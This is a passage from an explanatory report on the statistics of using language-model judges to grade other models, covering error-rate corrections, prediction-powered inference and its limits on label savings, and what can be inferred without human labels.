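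| PPI++, labels for each model, twice as many | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In mathematics the two models were practically tied, but the judge's raw scores put Qwen 2.5 ahead by 4.6 points, with an interval that excluded a tie. Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates nearly doubled the mistake, because using the same error rates for both models divides the difference between their raw scores by T − F, which was about 0.52 for Qwen. This division restores a real difference that the judge's errors have shrunk, but here it enlarged a difference that those errors had created.

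The false difference arose because Mistral Large treated the two models differently. It accepted 95% of Qwen's correct answers and 89% of Gemma's, and 43% of Qwen's wrong answers and 49% of Gemma's. Fiedler derives the error that borrowed rates cause in a model's corrected score. In this report's terms it is

error = [a × (T − T′) + (1 − a) × (F − F′)] / (T′ − F′)

where T and F are the judge's real rates for the model, and T′ and F′ are the borrowed ones. For Gemma 3 in mathematics this comes to about −5.4 points, most of the 7.3 points by which the correction underrated it. The differences of six points between the rates look harmless, but dividing by a small T′ − F′ magnifies them.

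Testing whether T − F is the same for both models catches only the worst cases. In biology, T − F clearly differed between the models, at 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, close enough that the difference could be chance, yet borrowing still produced a confident wrong answer. The test also requires labels for both models, so borrowing saves much less labelling.

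PPI++ did best overall, but in biology it overstated Gemma 3's lead by about 10 points, and its intervals did not contain the actual lead. The likely reason is an unlucky calibration sample. The judge is so weak that the method relies almost entirely on the labels, and Gemma 3 seems to have done unusually well on the labelled questions. The study's intervals are for one fixed split of the questions, so repeating the analysis with different splits would show how often this happens.

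A judge that treats every answer consistently can still have different error rates for different answer models, because the models produce different kinds of answers. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. Three judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successful attempts in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third.

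Suppose a judge accepts 88% of short successes, 36% of long ones and 10% of all failures. If four-fifths of one agent's successes are short, the judge accepts 78% of its successes (T). If only one-fifth of another agent's successes are short, its T is 46%. If the second agent succeeds on half of its tasks, its judged score would be 28%, and correcting that score with the first agent's rates would lower it to 27%, further from the true 50%.

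In the cited analysis, corrections based on the other agents' error rates were up to 9.7 points too high or 18.6 points too low. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis and caution that it does not prove length is the cause.

One remedy is to measure T and F separately for each kind of attempt, but this takes many labels. In a simulation with 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use, 600 labels gave an average error of 19 points, and 4,800 labels still gave nearly 8. Having experts label a random 12% of each agent's own attempts reduced the average error to about 2 points. This method resembles prediction-powered inference. It makes a prediction from both the verdict and the features of the attempt, and it stays unbiased even if that prediction is poor. In another simulation with four agents, using borrowed average rates never produced the right ranking in 250 repetitions.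 Random labelling kept each agent's average error below 0.3 points. The method has not yet been tested on real agents with live judges.

Evaluators may also keep adding labels until the interval looks decisive, but ordinary intervals aren't designed for repeated checks. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated a 95% interval after each of 3,000 attempts, it contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of simulations. A wider interval designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5%.

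### How many labels can a judge save?

The value of a judge can be expressed as a number of extra labels. If adding its verdicts halves the variance, 100 labels become as informative as 200. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no scores no unbiased method can multiply the labels by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. This holds however many answers the judge grades. In terms of the judge's acceptance rates,

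ρ² = a(1 − a) × (T − F)² / (p(1 − p))

The table applies the limit to judges from earlier sections.

| Judge | Actual accuracy of the answer model | Most that 100 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| T = 90%, F = 30% | 13% | 121 |
| T = 90%, F = 30% | 50% | 160 |
| T = 99%, F = 3% | 50% | 1,280 |
| o3, plain prompt | 13% | 105 |
| o3, pipeline of nine checks | 13% | 105 |

The pipeline removed nearly all of o3's gap on the exam questions, but it would save no more labels than the plain prompt. Eliminating the gap doesn't save labels by itself, because evaluators still need labels to find out that the gap is zero. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones has no gap on a model that is right 90% of the time, and it agrees with the labels on 82% of the answers. But its verdicts are unrelated to whether an answer is correct, so adding them to 100 labels makes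 the accuracy estimate no more precise.

The main theorem assumes that the judge's verdicts match the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are correct. Under that assumption, ρ² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. The reason is clearest when the model is very accurate. If it is right 90% of the time, a judge that errs on one verdict in ten makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find.

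This limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than every available judge. Estimating the accuracy of a 90% model to within three points takes about 384 random labels, or at least 192 with the help of a judge that is no better than the model. Dorner and colleagues found that the actual reduction was usually smaller. On the multiple-choice test MMLU and the chatbot test MT-Bench, judges cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

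The theorem has clear exceptions:

- Some answers are far easier to check than to produce, so a judge can be more accurate than the model it grades. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises from two to four.
- Probabilities can carry more information than yes-or-no verdicts. Using them, Llama 3.1 405B slightly exceeded a factor of two on Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate. For a model stronger than the judge, the factor stayed below two.
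- Evaluators can sample more labels from some groups of answers than from others. In the paper's tests, this rarely allowed a judge to do better than halve the labels for leading models.

The theorem also doesn't cover a test on which the model is right less than half the time, because the theorem's two conditions then contradict each other. But the limit based on ρ still applies. On the very hard exam, the low correlation between o3's verdicts and the key kept the saving to about 5%.

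### What can be learned without any labels?

Without labels or further assumptions, a judge's score is compatible with any actual accuracy from 0% to 100%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that this holds however many judges vote and however often each repeats its verdict. The data alone can't rule out that the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Assuming that judges accept correct answers at least as often as wrong ones doesn't help, because a useless judge, which accepts both equally often, also satisfies that assumption.

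Minimum standards for the judge narrow the range of possible actual accuracies. If the judge accepts at least 90% of correct answers and at most 30% of wrong ones, a reported accuracy of 37.8% implies an actual accuracy between 11% and 42%. It is 11% if the judge accepts every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones, and 42% if it accepts 90% of the correct answers and no wrong ones. These standards usually come from labels on similar answers.

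Ranking models requires less information than scoring them. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that one judge can rank answer models correctly without labels, given enough answers. This holds if the judge grades answers as correct or incorrect, accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and has the same error rates for every model. With three or more grades, the guarantee disappears even with unlimited data, because a model's extra middle grades could come from good answers marked down or poor ones marked up. Mistral Large, for one, failed the equal-error-rate condition.

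If three judges make independent errors, the pattern of their agreement is enough to calculate both the actual accuracy and each judge's error rates without labels. This is because any agreement beyond chance must come from whether the answers are actually correct. Ameur and colleagues give the formulas and show that two judges are not enough.

The weakest assumption is that judges err independently, since real judges make many of the same errors. In the extreme case, three copies of the judge that reports 37.8% would agree on every answer. The formulas would then rate all three as perfect and return 37.8% for a model that is right 13% of the time.

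Asking one model several times has the same weakness. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated verdicts on the same item for every model and prompt it examined. Standard label-free estimates that ignored these correlations were biased and overconfident. The paper's alternative adds a term for the correlation. This can account for a judge's tendency to repeat itself, but a mistake the judge makes every time still looks like a correct verdict unless someone labels the answer.
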